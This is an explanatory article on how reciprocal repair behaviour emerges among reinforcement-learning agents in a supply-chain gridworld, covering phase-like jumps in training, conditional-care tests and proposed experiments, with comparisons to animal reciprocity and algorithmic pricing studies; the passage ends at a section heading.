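| Care reciprocity (S) | How evenly does care run both ways within pairs? |
| Care direction (D) | Does care go mainly toward the source or the exit? |
| Group reward | How much do the agents earn together? |
| System efficiency | What share of the entering units reaches a sink? |
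| Equality | How evenly do the agents share the reward? |
| Sustainability | When in the episode do the agents earn their reward? |

### Which measurements would establish reciprocal care

Establishing reciprocal care between two agents requires the number of repairs and both of the pair's entries in C, to check that help goes both ways in more than trivial amounts. S is a useful summary for the whole group, preferably reported alongside the score of agents that help indiscriminately. The agents' individual rewards are also needed, because reciprocity can only explain why self-interested agents keep helping if an agent that stopped would end up with less reward.

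Testing whether care is conditional requires an experiment, such as replacing one partner with a selfish agent and observing whether the other still helps it. S does little to help interpret the result. Suppose two agents each give 0.4, and one is then replaced by an agent that never helps. If the remaining agent keeps giving 0.4, S falls from 1 to 0 even though its help is unconditional. If the remaining agent stops, both amounts are 0 and S is undefined.

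The share of the partner's own breakdowns that the remaining agent repairs is a better quantity to compare before and after the replacement. The entries of C are less suitable because their denominator includes breakdowns at every center, and replacing one agent can change how often all the centers break down. Even a clear drop in the share of the partner's breakdowns repaired would not by itself show that the agent is responding to whether its partner has helped, since it may be responding to its partner's need or to the state of its own center.

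## The phases in which care is learned, and why they are abrupt

On the supply chain, rewards and repairs rose in a few sudden jumps during training, separated by long stretches in which little changed. Bakker and colleagues call these stretches phases. In the two training runs they describe phase by phase, the agents first learned to repair centers upstream, which can benefit an agent even if it gets no help in return, and learned to reciprocate later. The researchers suggest that the jumps occur because an agent that discovers a better strategy by exploring can quickly exploit it. They did not test this explanation, and there are several more specific ones in other research on learning agents.

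### The first published run

The first run had four phases. "Agent 1" again means whichever agent is at center 1.

Phase 1 lasted about 20 million steps, or roughly 20,000 episodes. The agents learned to move and process units. They also tried some upstream repairs, but had not yet learned when a repair brings more reward. Agent 1 earned the most and each agent further downstream earned less, as one would expect without reliable repairs.

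In phase 2, which ended after about 40 million steps, agent 2 began to repair center 1 consistently because this brought it more units. Agents 3 and 4 did the same to a lesser extent. This was the first steady care in the run, and it was directed upstream.

Phase 3 ended after about 120 million steps. Agent 2 learned that its repairs benefited it only while its own center worked, and agent 1 began to repair center 2 in return. The reciprocity score S rose suddenly, and agent 2's reward rose steeply. Over the same period, agent 4 started to repair center 3 for the same reason that agent 2 had started to repair center 1.

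In phase 4, agent 3 learned to repair center 4, because agent 4 helped only while its own center worked. An appreciable number of units reached the sink only after that.

The rules of the world show why that took so long. Suppose agents 1 and 2 keep their own centers running all the time. If agent 4 never repairs center 3, it processes about 2.3 units on average before either center 3 or center 4 breaks. If it repairs center 3 every time, it processes 4 units on average before its own center breaks. To earn more, it needs another agent to repair center 4. Helping without return therefore adds fewer than two units per episode to agent 4's reward, while an exchange of help can add dozens.

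The rules also suggest that the exchange between agents 1 and 2 developed slowly because each agent benefited from its new behavior only once the other had started to change. As long as agent 2 repaired center 1 whether or not center 2 worked, agent 1 gained nothing by repairing center 2. It had an incentive to do so only once agent 2 began to repair center 1 only when center 2 worked. But agent 2 had little to gain from this change at first. With center 2 out of order, it earned nothing wherever it stood, and waiting on its own processing tile could benefit it only if agent 1 sometimes came to help with the repair.

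### A second run with a different outcome

Bakker and colleagues describe another run in their appendix. It also had four phases, but they took longer and the agents learned different things in them.

| Phase | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Until 20 million steps: agents process units and try some upstream repairs | Until 80 million steps: agent 4 starts to repair center 1 |
| 2 | Until 40 million: agent 2 repairs center 1, as do agents 3 and 4 to a lesser extent | Until 130 million: agents 2 and 3 also repair center 1 |
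| 3 | Until 120 million: agent 1 returns agent 2's help, and agent 4 starts to repair center 3 | Until 200 million: agent 3 repairs center 2, and agent 4 repairs center 3 to a lesser extent |
| 4 | After 120 million: agent 3 returns agent 4's help | Until 350 million: agent 3 returns agent 4's help |

Agent 4 was the first to repair center 1, which is a little surprising because agent 2 gains more from a repair there and learned it first in the other run. But agent 4 gives up the least by leaving its center, and the circular layout may also have helped, since it probably puts the last center close to the first. The size of the incentive evidently did not determine the order in which the agents learned, so chance may have played a large part.

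The second run also ended with a different pattern of care. Bakker and colleagues report consistent reciprocity only between agents 3 and 4, whereas in the first run it also developed between agents 1 and 2. The second pattern makes sense because center 4 is the only one that no other agent needs for its own supply, so the link between agents 3 and 4 is the only place where the chain needs reciprocity to keep running.

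The same world and learning algorithm produced two reciprocal pairs in one run and only one in another, so the study's main finding should be read with some caution. The first run alone would suggest that reciprocity is the normal relationship between neighbors on the chain, but in the second run much of the help went upstream and was never returned.

### What the average of eight runs hides

When Bakker and colleagues average the results of all eight runs, the curves rise more smoothly and show no clear phases, because the jumps come at different times in different runs. At 150 million steps, the first run was already in phase 4, while the second was in phase 3 and had no consistent reciprocity, so the average of their reciprocity scores describes neither run.

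When eight runs are averaged, a sudden rise in one run raises the average by only an eighth as much. If the runs rise at different times, the averaged curve looks like gradual learning even if no agent learned gradually. The shaded 95 percent intervals around the averaged curves don't show whether this happened, because they measure how uncertain the average is, not what a typical run looks like.

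Averages can also mislead after learning has finished. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of independent learners on small games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The learners used neural networks to estimate the value of each action. When they explored by occasionally taking a random action, training in the prisoner's dilemma settled at one of two points. Averaging the two would give a set of values that no pair had learned. The averaged reciprocity score on the supply chain may likewise combine runs that settled at different points, since scores varied widely between runs even at the end of training.

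Individual runs are therefore the right place to look for phases, but two runs support only limited conclusions. They show that care can develop in jumps and that the order and the outcome can vary. Bakker and colleagues call the behaviors in these two runs "archetypal" for all eight, which, if accurate, means that the phases are not peculiar to one run. But the researchers selected the two runs, so one can't use them to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Two reciprocal pairs may have formed in most runs or in only a few. Printing the final care matrices of all eight runs, as the researchers did for one of the branching chains, would show how often each outcome occurred.

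The number of phases is also less certain than the division into four suggests. The paper gives no rule for where one phase ends and the next begins. In phase 3 of the first run, agent 1 began to return help and agent 4 began to give it. Another researcher might have counted these two changes as separate phases.

### Help pays more once the partner helps

One explanation for the jumps is that the more an agent's partner helps, the more the agent gains from helping. While both rarely help, neither gains much from helping, so both learn slowly. As they help more often, the gain grows and they learn faster.

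A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Geng and colleagues derive an equation for the average behavior of a slowly updating actor-critic learner. According to this equation, the probability of an action changes in proportion to that probability, multiplied by how much the action's return exceeds the average return of the current policy. Suppose there are just two actions, helping with probability p and not helping with probability 1 − p. Helping then exceeds the average by (1 − p) times its advantage over not helping, so p changes at a rate proportional to:

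p(1 − p) × (return from helping − return from not helping)

If the advantage of helping is constant, one can set it to 1 and get dp/dt = p(1 − p). Now suppose instead that the advantage is equal to the probability that the partner helps, and that both agents learn at the same pace, so that this probability is also p. The equation becomes:

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)

The time needed to go from one value of p to another is the difference between the values of ln(p/(1 − p)) − 1/p at the two points. The results are as follows, in arbitrary units of time:

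| Change in the probability of helping | Constant advantage | Advantage that grows with the partner's help |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 2.4 | 92 |
| From 10% to 90% | 4.4 | 13 |

The slow start takes about half as long as the main rise when the advantage is constant, and seven times as long when the advantage depends on the partner. In the second case, help stays rare for most of the run and then quickly becomes regular, even though the learning rule is the same throughout and no agent makes a sudden discovery.

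The length of the wait depends heavily on how often the agents help at first. If both start at half a percent of the time, they need about 193 units of time to reach 10 percent, roughly twice as long as if they start at 1 percent. Small differences early in training can lead to large differences in when the jump occurs, which fits the different timing of the two published runs.

The calculation leaves out any reward an agent gives up by helping. If it gives some up, helping a partner that rarely helps is a net loss. For example, if the advantage of helping is p − 0.05, two agents that each help 3 percent of the time would learn to help less, and the plateau would end only if something else, such as chance, carried them past 5 percent. On the supply chain, an agent can avoid most of this loss by helping only when it has nothing to do at its own center. An agent that leaves a working center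 does face such a threshold.

The rules of the supply chain make the jumps in reward even steeper. Suppose agent 2 eventually repairs a fraction q of the breakdowns at center 1, and the rest disable the center until the episode ends. Ignoring the time limit, agent 1 then processes an average of 4/(1 − q) units, compared with 4 without any repairs. That is 8 units if agent 2 repairs half of the breakdowns and 40 if it repairs 90 percent, though the time limit makes the latter figure slightly lower.

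Most of the reward therefore comes from making help reliable, not from starting to help. So do most of the repairs, because a repaired center can break down and be repaired again. On average, center 1 gets one repair per episode if q is 50 percent and nine if q is 90 percent. Bakker and colleagues plot rewards and total repairs, and both would rise sharply late in training even if q increased at a steady pace. Some of the abruptness in their graphs may come from this arithmetic. Plotting the share of breakdowns that the agents repaired would show how much of it comes from sudden changes in the agents' behavior.

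### When learning one thing holds up another

The jumps might also have a cause inside each agent. Every agent on the supply chain uses a single neural network at all four centers, so an update that improves its behavior at one center can make it worse at another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows how this kind of conflict can cause plateaus in learners whose goal has several parts, such as different tasks, opponents or starting points. In this account, plateaus appear when both progress on one part sets back another and the learner improves slowly on any part where it still performs badly.

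Reinforcement learning often meets the second condition because agents generate their own training data. An agent that almost never repairs a center collects almost no data on what happens after a repair. In supervised learning, by contrast, the learner receives correct answers however bad its own are.

The simplest example that Schaul and colleagues use has two situations and two actions. In each situation, a different action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The policy has one adjustable number for each situation and a third that both situations share, which makes one of the actions more likely in both. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of choosing the right action in the two situations, and let u₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and u₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). In the limit of small steps, the probabilities change at these rates:

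dJ₁/dt = 2u₁² − u₁u₂

dJ₂/dt = 2u₂² − u₁u₂

Suppose J₁ is 10 percent and J₂ is 30 percent, so u₁ is 0.09 and u₂ is 0.21. J₂ then rises at a rate of about 0.069, while J₁ falls at about 0.003. The learner gets worse in the first situation even though the right action there would bring just as much reward. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region. Once the learner has mastered the second situation, u₂ is close to 0 and J₁ can rise again, but it may have fallen very low by then. At 1 percent, J₁ rises more than 600 times more slowly than it would at 50 percent, and the total reward stays almost flat while J₁ is that low.

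Schaul and colleagues checked that the plateaus depend on both conditions. Very flat plateaus largely disappeared when they either gave each situation its own parameters or trained the learner on data from random exploration instead of its own choices. In larger versions with eight situations, learners typically mastered about three before reaching a first plateau. They then tended to learn the rest one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last.

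That pattern looks a lot like the supply chain, where the agents also learned one new kind of help after another. The published phase lengths fit the pattern only loosely. The first three phases of the first run lasted about 20, 20 and 80 million steps, and the four phases of the second run lasted about 80, 50, 70 and 150 million. The last of these phases was the longest in each run, but the phases did not get steadily longer. Later phases might also take longer simply because reciprocity is harder to learn than upstream help.

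Some evidence from the supply chain suggests that conflict between learning at different centers was not the main obstacle. In the second run, agents first learned to repair center 1 from center 4, and then from centers 2 and 3, so learning at one center may have helped at the others. Agents that always held the same center did not learn to care at all, even though their networks faced no conflict between centers. If that conflict had been the main obstacle, these agents should have learned to help sooner. However, fixing an agent's center also changes what it experiences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the conflict. The agent's network could also still face conflicts between different skills at the same center, such as processing units and leaving to make a repair.

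Schaul and colleagues caution that many deep reinforcement learning systems learn without plateaus, even in complex worlds. Their equations also show that learning can start slowly without any conflict. Without the shared parameter, the probability J of the right action changes at a rate proportional to J²(1 − J)², so going from 1 to 10 percent takes about three and a half times as long as going from 10 to 90 percent. This learner has no partner and only one thing to learn, so one can't tell what caused a plateau from the shape of the learning curve alone.

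### Lucky escapes and slow drift

The explanations so far don't depend on chance, but chance can also move a group of learners out of a stable state. They would never leave that state if every update followed the average of their experience. But each update uses a limited sample, so a run of unusual experiences can push them into a different state.

Geng and colleagues study this effect in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best if both cooperate, but a player that cooperates alone gets nothing. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player that defects against a cooperator gets 2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The researchers have a Q-learner play against a copy of itself, starting from defection. The learner plays a batch of B games before each update, then adjusts its estimates using the average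 over the batch.

A small batch can by chance contain several games in which both players explored by cooperating. Cooperation then looks better than it usually is among defectors, and the learner may switch to it. Larger batches make this much less likely. The random variation in an update shrinks with the square root of the batch size, but the rate of switching falls far more steeply. For rare exploration and large batches of B games, the leading term of the paper's formula makes the rate of escape from defection proportional to e^(−0.625B) with these payoffs and a learning rate of 0.1. Ten more games per batch would make an escape about 500 times rarer. The rate of leaving cooperation is proportional to e^(−40B), so a learner that has switched to cooperation almost never goes back.

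In the simulations, too, smaller batches led to cooperation sooner. Geng and colleagues attribute other escapes from defection to the same kind of noise, including those in a repeated donation game where agents could remember the last round. Their graphs show averages over 100 runs, so the individual switches aren't visible, just as they aren't in the averaged supply chain curves.

It is hard to say how much noise of this kind there was on the supply chain. Each update used 1,600 steps, in 16 stretches of 100, but successive steps in a gridworld are very similar, and early in training only a few would have involved a repair. The agents may therefore have learned about repairs from very small samples. It is also unclear whether the phases were stable states. If agent 2 was slowly becoming more selective throughout phase 2, for example, the learners did not need luck to leave it.

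A slow change of this sort can stay hidden for a long time. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) simulated two independent Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma without memory. In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 90 and 70 percent. They soon seemed to settle on mutual cooperation and stayed there for about two million steps. Then cooperation collapsed, and the agents eventually cycled endlessly between cooperating more and less.

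Goll and colleagues trace the long calm to the way a Q-learning agent updates its estimate only for the action it has just taken. An agent that nearly always cooperates rarely tries defection, so its estimate for defection stays too low for a long time. Each rare trial raises the estimate a little, until it is high enough that the agent defects more often. The researchers reproduced the long calm and the later collapse with equations that contain no randomness. Older models, which in effect assume that agents update all their estimates at every step, had predicted that behavior would settle within a few hundred steps.

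They call this kind of calm metastable, meaning it looks permanent but is not. In their example, cooperation comes first and then breaks down, which is the reverse of what happens in the supply chain. Their exact mechanism can't carry over, because the supply chain agents don't keep a separate estimate for each action. But the critic in an actor-critic agent also learns only from situations the agent experiences. Its estimates for situations that follow a rare repair may therefore be poor, and may improve too slowly to affect rewards for a long time.

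The result also raises doubt about whether the final pattern of care was lasting. Bakker and colleagues trained their agents for a billion steps, so in the first run up to 880 million steps remained after phase 3, much longer than any earlier phase. That gives some reason to think the pattern was lasting. But in the example from Goll and colleagues, cooperation also lasted thousands of times longer than the short period in which it formed, so a flat curve is not enough to show that the agents have stopped learning.

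### How one could tell the explanations apart

Bakker and colleagues did not test any of these explanations on the supply chain, and all of them could be true at once. What an agent loses by helping might create a threshold, two agents might cross it by chance, and the growing advantage of helping might then speed up the rest of the change. Experiments could show how much each factor contributes.

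One could test whether the partner's behavior causes the slow start by training a new agent at center 1 alongside a fixed partner at center 2. While its own center works, the partner would repair center 1 at a set rate, for instance 10, 50 or 90 percent of the time. If mutual dependence is important, the new agent should learn to repair center 2 much faster with a reliable partner, and its learning curve should have a shorter plateau than when both agents learn together.

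For conflicts within the network, Schaul and colleagues suggest training a separate network for each part of the task on the same fixed data. On the supply chain, this would mean recording experience from all four centers and comparing one shared network with four separate ones. They also recommend a larger network, or training with more data that does not come from the agent's current policy. If the plateaus become shorter, interference probably contributed to them. Keeping each agent at one center, as Bakker and colleagues did, changes both the network's task and its data, so it cannot separate their effects.

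The easiest way to study the role of luck is to save all eight networks in the middle of a plateau and resume training many times with different random numbers. If the jump depends on a lucky sample, it should come at very different times in the copies, and saving the networks later in the plateau should not change the average time from resuming to the jump. If a hidden change is building up, the copies should jump at similar times, and those saved later should jump sooner after training resumes.

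Changing the batch size would also test whether the jumps depend on luck, since larger batches should delay them if noise causes them. The comparison would have to count updates as well as steps, because an agent with larger batches makes fewer updates from the same amount of experience, which could delay the jumps even if noise plays no part.

The recurrence plots used by Rudd-Jones and colleagues can reveal hidden changes within a plateau. They mark every pair of moments at which the learners' parameters are nearly the same. If the parameters barely change during a phase, that phase should appear as a solid square. If they drift slowly, moments far apart in the phase should no longer match. For the supply chain, comparing action probabilities in a fixed set of situations would be better, because a large network can change its parameters without changing its behavior.

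The other measures that Rudd-Jones and colleagues use are less suited to this problem. They include the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly two nearly identical learning processes move apart, and the distribution of parameter values that the learners visit in the long run. Rudd-Jones and colleagues estimate both after discarding the early part of training, which is when most of the jumps on the supply chain happen.

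### Phases of training and phases of settings

In the supply chain study, a phase is a stretch of time within one training run. Physicists usually use the word for different forms of the same substance, such as ice and liquid water, and a phase diagram shows which form to expect at a given temperature and pressure. Research on learning agents also uses the word in this second sense, for ranges of settings that lead to similar behavior.

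*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) maps such ranges for agents that must reach a common goal on a square grid. The grids are 8 to 32 tiles wide, and agents occupy about 3 to 50 percent of the tiles. The study covers 19 combinations of size and density, with 50 training runs for each. An agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.005 for each step, so the task tests whether agents can avoid getting in each other's way, not whether they give up reward to help one another.

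Yamaguchi describes each combination with two numbers. The success rate is the share of test episodes in which all agents reach the goal. The stability index is high when the errors in the agents' value estimates vary little during training. Small, uncrowded grids score high on both, which Yamaguchi calls the coordinated phase. Large or crowded grids fall in a "jammed/disordered" phase with almost no success. In the fragile region between the two phases, coordination repeatedly forms and collapses.

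The boundaries in this map depend partly on how Yamaguchi drew them. The reference point for each measure is its 60th percentile over the 19 combinations, so barring ties, about eight combinations must lie above it however well or badly the agents do. Adding more crowded grids to the experiment would move the reference point, even if the results on the original grids stayed the same. Yamaguchi then calculates how far each combination is from the reference point and draws the boundaries at a distance of about 0.4. Results that change smoothly could also produce such a map, so the map alone doesn't show a sharp transition. The steep fall in the success rate with density is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the reference point.

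The agents in this experiment are also less independent than the title suggests. Unlike the supply chain agents, they share network parameters and a store of past experience, so one agent's experience changes how all of them behave.

A sudden change during training and a sharp boundary between settings can each occur without the other. In the calculation with p²(1 − p), behavior changes abruptly during training although all settings stay the same. Agents could also learn gradually in every run and still end up behaving very differently on either side of a critical density. Bakker and colleagues suggest that larger groups of agents might show effects resembling phase transitions more clearly. Finding phases in the physicist's sense on the supply chain would require varying a setting, such as the distance between centers, in small steps and checking whether the final amount of reciprocity changes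 sharply at some point.

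## Whether the care depends on being returned

By the end of the first training run, agents 3 and 4 were repairing each other's centers, but the number of repairs couldn't show whether either agent would have stopped if the other had. To test for strict tit-for-tat, where an agent repairs its partner's center if and only if the partner does the same, Bakker and colleagues replaced agent 3 with a selfish agent and measured care again. Agent 4 stopped helping the selfish agent. Its care was therefore conditional, but a much simpler rule than tit-for-tat would have led to the same result.

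### The substitution test

For the test, which took place after training, the researchers assigned centers 1, 2 and 4 to agents trained without self-repair. They assigned center 3 to an agent trained with fast self-repair, where a broken center had a one-in-ten chance of repairing itself at every step. That agent had never learned to care for others.

The selfish agent did not repair center 4, and agent 4 did not repair center 3. Bakker and colleagues conclude that their agents had learned that care is beneficial only if the partner returns it, "and thus if their own processing center is also being cared for", and had not learned to care unconditionally.

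The published rules suggest how large the difference should be. At the stated entry rate, center 3 can break down up to about 25 times in an episode if an agent keeps repairing it. If agent 4 helped unconditionally, it would make most of those repairs even while its own center was out of order. If it helped only until its own center broke, it would process four units on average, and each of the first three would have had a one-in-four chance of breaking center 3 on the way, which comes to 0.75 repairs per episode. Agents 1 and 2 might have up to 50 breakdowns between them in the same episode, so agent 4's entry in the care matrix would be only around 0.015.

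Agent 4 also presumably learned nothing during the test. If so, its policy already contained the change in behavior, and something in the episode triggered it, though the test does not show what.

### A simpler rule that gives the same result

Agent 4 might follow a partner-memory rule, remembering whether agent 3 has been helping and treating it accordingly. Or it might follow an own-center rule, repairing upstream centers only while its own center works. An agent can follow the own-center rule without any information about its partner, because it only has to see whether its own center is broken, which the image probably shows.

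In the substitution test, both rules lead to almost the same behavior. Agent 4 cannot observe any neglect until center 4 breaks for the first time. After that, the selfish agent leaves the center broken, so agent 4 has both a neglectful partner and a broken center for the rest of the episode. The rules disagree only when one of these occurs without the other:

| | Agent 3 has been helping | Agent 3 has not been helping |
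|---|---|---|
| **Center 4 works** | Both rules: help | Own-center rule: help. Partner-memory rule: no help |
| **Center 4 is broken** | Own-center rule: no help. Partner-memory rule: help | Both rules: no help |

The standard world rarely produces the top right case, because a broken center 4 works again only after another agent has helped to repair it. The bottom left case occurs regularly but briefly, between a breakdown and agent 3's arrival. This case isn't very informative, since even an agent that remembered its partner's help would have good reason to wait at its own center, where it must be for the repair.

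*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) gives an example of why separating such confounded causes requires an intervention. An agent had to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. During training, the reward was always on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. The agent went to the correct side in about 99 percent of trials. When the experimenters moved the reward independently of the floor, the agent's success rate fell to about 50 percent, because it had been using the floor to choose a side. A second agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and reward position, still found the reward more than 99 percent of the time.

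The own-center rule seems the more likely explanation for the supply chain, partly because Bakker and colleagues write that agent 4 "only repairs when its own processing center is fixed". The incentives in training also favor this rule. While center 4 works, repairing center 3 restores agent 4's supply even if agent 3 has neglected agent 4. If agent 4 refused, it would lose units, and agent 3 could not make amends because center 4 would need no repair. Refusing could benefit agent 4 only if it made agent 3 more likely to help at the next breakdown.

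### How a broken center can stand in for memory

The own-center rule can still act as reciprocity. To get help with center 3, agent 3 has to keep center 4 working, just as it would if agent 4 remembered each time agent 3 had helped. The help stops if agent 3 neglects center 4 and resumes if agent 3 repairs it. Agent 4 does not have to remember the neglect because the condition of its center already shows it.

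In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study how an environment can serve as an agent's memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees another observation came earlier. In their example, a reader who sees a folded page corner can be sure they saw that page unfolded before. They prove that an artifact makes part of an agent's history redundant, so the agent can predict its next observation equally well with less stored information.

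In the experiments, agents searched for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. One simple learner with 16 adjustable weights per action could see the shortest path marked on the ground. It collected more reward than a learner of the same design that had 64 weights but saw no path. The agents had no special mechanism for using the path as a memory aid.

A broken center is a less exact record than a folded page. It shows that the center worked earlier in the episode, but not that any agent has neglected it, because a center looks the same one step after breaking as it does 500 steps after. A working center doesn't show who repaired it, or whether it has ever needed repair. The state of center 4 is a good guide to agent 3's conduct only because agent 3 is usually the one that repairs it.

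In a simpler game, Geng and colleagues formally link a rule that depends only on the state of the environment to Grim Trigger, a strategy that permanently stops helping after the partner's first refusal. The own-center rule is more forgiving, since a single repair restores agent 4's help.

### Reciprocity toward whom?

Biologists distinguish direct reciprocity from generalized reciprocity, in which an animal that has been helped will help anyone. According to *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, generalized reciprocity requires an animal to remember being helped, but not to recognize individuals.

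That memory can take the form of a changed internal state. In *Cooperation dynamics of generalized reciprocity in state-based social dilemmas* (2018), each individual decides whether to cooperate based on an internal state that reflects its past experience. Barta, McNamara and colleagues found in *Cooperation among non-relatives evolves by state-dependent generalized reciprocity* (2010) that cooperation of this kind can evolve even in large groups. The own-center rule is similar, but the relevant state is outside the agent, in its processing center. The rule also doesn't require any earlier help, because every center works at the start of an episode.

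Researchers can tell direct from generalized reciprocity by offering a choice of recipients. In *Working dogs cooperate among one another by generalised reciprocity*, Gfrerer and Taborsky (2017) trained dogs to provide food to another dog. The dogs did this more often after another dog had helped them, but they helped unfamiliar dogs as readily as their former helpers. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* reports the opposite pattern in superb starlings. The help a bird had received from a particular group member predicted its help to that member (coefficient 1.20, interval 0.71 to 1.69). The coefficient for the total help it had received from the group was only 0.20, and its interval included zero.

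Agent 4 had no comparable choice in the substitution test. Bakker and colleagues discuss only whether agent 4 helped agent 3, not whether it also stopped helping agents 1 and 2. Even if it stopped, either rule could explain it, because agent 4 gains nothing from any upstream repair while its own center is broken.

### An unfamiliar partner at a single position

The test covered only agent 4's upstream help. The researchers did not report testing whether agent 3's downstream help to agent 4, which is harder to explain, depends on being returned.

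Counting repairs could mislead in that test. Suppose a selfish agent takes center 4 and never repairs center 3. Once center 3 breaks, no more units reach center 4, so center 4 cannot keep breaking. Agent 3 would then make at most one more repair there, even if it helped unconditionally. The number of repairs would fall because fewer were needed, which is another reason to compare the shares of breakdowns repaired.

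The selfish agent was also a stranger from a different world, so it may have differed from the usual partners in more than its lack of care. If the selfish agent wandered off when its center broke, agent 4 could have gone to help but been unable to complete the repair alone, and the care matrix would have shown no help. This is speculative, since self-repair also gives an agent a reason to wait at its center, but recording how often agent 4 went to the repair tile would settle the question.

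Research on automated pricing shows how much an unfamiliar partner can matter. In simulations, two sellers that set prices by Q-learning often learn to keep prices high. If the experimenters force one seller to undercut the other, the other cuts its price too, and then both prices rise again. Many researchers have interpreted this as punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reproduced the pattern in 1,024 trained pairs and then tested it with learning switched off.

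When the researchers forced one seller to raise its price, which benefits the other, the other still cut its price in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of previous prices led back to the same final pattern, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance. When the researchers matched sellers from different training runs, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, even though none of the sellers had become less cooperative.

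Agent 4 might likewise have stopped helping because its partner was unfamiliar. The supply chain agents trained in changing groups, so they should depend less on one partner than the pricing pairs did. Still, the obvious control is to pair agent 4 with a caring agent from another training run. If agent 4 stopped helping that agent too, the original result would be weak evidence that it was responding to its partner's selfishness.

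Evidence from pricing is mixed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports a reward-and-punishment pattern in every run that reached equilibrium play, with less variation than in earlier Q-learning experiments. But the forced deviation was the seller's best reply to the rival's last price, so this result alone doesn't show whether sellers respond this way only to undercutting.

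Bakker and colleagues also tested only one kind of selfish agent, one that never helps. The pricing results suggest testing subtler kinds. Undercutting for one period and then returning to the old policy was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, but the best possible deviation raised a seller's profit by 17.5 percent on average. A partner at center 3 that repaired center 4 only when convenient might similarly keep most of agent 4's help while giving less in return.

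Scripted partners would make the comparison cleaner. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) tests trained agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one partner that always defects and another that always cooperates. It measures reciprocity as the difference in how often an agent defects against the two. On the supply chain, two scripted versions of agent 3 could behave identically except that only one repairs center 4. This would remove the problem of unfamiliar habits, but it would still be unclear whether another agent was responding to agent 3's help or to the state of center 4.

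### Experiments that would separate the two rules

Better statistics on ordinary episodes would help only a little. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes et al., 2019) trained a network to predict agents' actions from recorded play and used it to estimate how much each agent influenced the others. The estimated influence was 0.97 on agents given an added reward for matching another agent's contributions, compared with 0.27 between ordinary selfish agents. On the supply chain, a high value could mean that agent 4 was responding to agent 3 directly, or only to the center that agent 3 had repaired.

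*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) separates two influences on an agent's cooperation that are easy to confuse in a repeated game, the partner's last move and the agent's own. The agent's own last move mattered more in all five language models tested, although four of them also responded positively to the partner's cooperation. A similar comparison for agent 4 would need enough episodes in which agent 3's conduct and the state of center 4 don't match, and experimenters would have to create most of these episodes. The experiments below are proposals, and Bakker and colleagues do not report running them.

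**Mending center 4 automatically while agent 3 stays selfish** is the most direct test because it creates the missing case in which center 4 works despite neglect. The own-center rule predicts that agent 4 will keep repairing center 3, while the partner-memory rule predicts that it will stop once agent 3 has ignored a breakdown. A center that mends itself would be new to agent 4, so the experimenters should also try a scripted helper that walks to the repair tile. If agent 4 keeps helping only when the scripted helper is used, it may be responding to help from any agent, as in generalized reciprocity.

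To test how agent 4 responds when agent 3 resumes caring, a caring agent could take control of agent 3 halfway through the episode. Under the own-center rule, agent 4 should start helping again as soon as center 4 works, however long the neglect lasted. An agent that remembers only its partner's most recent response would do the same, so this experiment cannot rule out every form of partner memory. It could still show whether agent 4 refuses to help again or takes longer to resume after longer neglect.

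The experimenters could replace a caring agent 3 with a selfish one mid-episode, while center 4 works. Both rules predict that agent 4 will keep helping until the newcomer first leaves center 4 broken. If agent 4 stops earlier, the newcomer's unfamiliar behavior is probably the cause.

Testing whether an agent is loyal to a particular partner requires two partners it could help. One of the study's branching chains splits after center 1 and joins again before center 4, so agent 4 receives units through both center 2 and center 3. Suppose agent 2 always repairs center 4 and agent 3 never does. Agent 4 should repair both centers 2 and 3 if it follows the own-center rule, but favor agent 2 if it is reciprocating directly. The experiment would need trained agents that normally help at both centers.

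One test is to remove the agent's memory. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* reports a comparable experiment in another maze, where a cue at the start showed which way to turn at the end. One agent had an LSTM, like the supply chain agents, and the other had no internal memory. Both chose correctly in at least 97 percent of ordinary trials. The agent without internal memory walked along a different wall for each cue, so its position showed it which way to turn. When the experimenters pushed the agents to the opposite wall, the agent with an LSTM still chose correctly in more than 99 percent of trials. The agent without internal memory did so in 11 percent of trials with one cue and less than 1 percent with the other.

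In the supply chain, experimenters could clear agent 4's LSTM just after agent 3 has neglected a breakdown and center 4 has been repaired automatically. The own-center rule predicts no change in helping. Under the partner-memory rule, agent 4 should lose its record of the neglect and treat agent 3 like a new partner. Clearing the LSTM could also disrupt ordinary skills, such as reaching a repair tile, so a drop in helping would be hard to interpret.

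A better version would swap memories instead of erasing them. The experimenters would save the LSTM's contents from one episode with a helpful agent 3 and from another with a selfish one, then load each into agent 4 in the same visible scene, with center 4 working and center 3 broken. If agent 4 helps equally often with both memories, it is responding to what it sees. If it helps less with the memory of the selfish partner, its care depends at least partly on how the partner behaved.

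## What strengthens or weakens reciprocal care

Agents on the supply chain help each other because centers break and owners cannot mend them alone, so the amount of help should depend on the setup. Bakker and colleagues changed four features of it: whether centers can mend themselves, whether agents always hold the same position, how far apart the centers are, and how the path branches. They averaged the results of each experiment over eight training runs. Self-repair and fixed positions weakened reciprocal care or prevented it.

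### Self-repair removes the reason to help downstream

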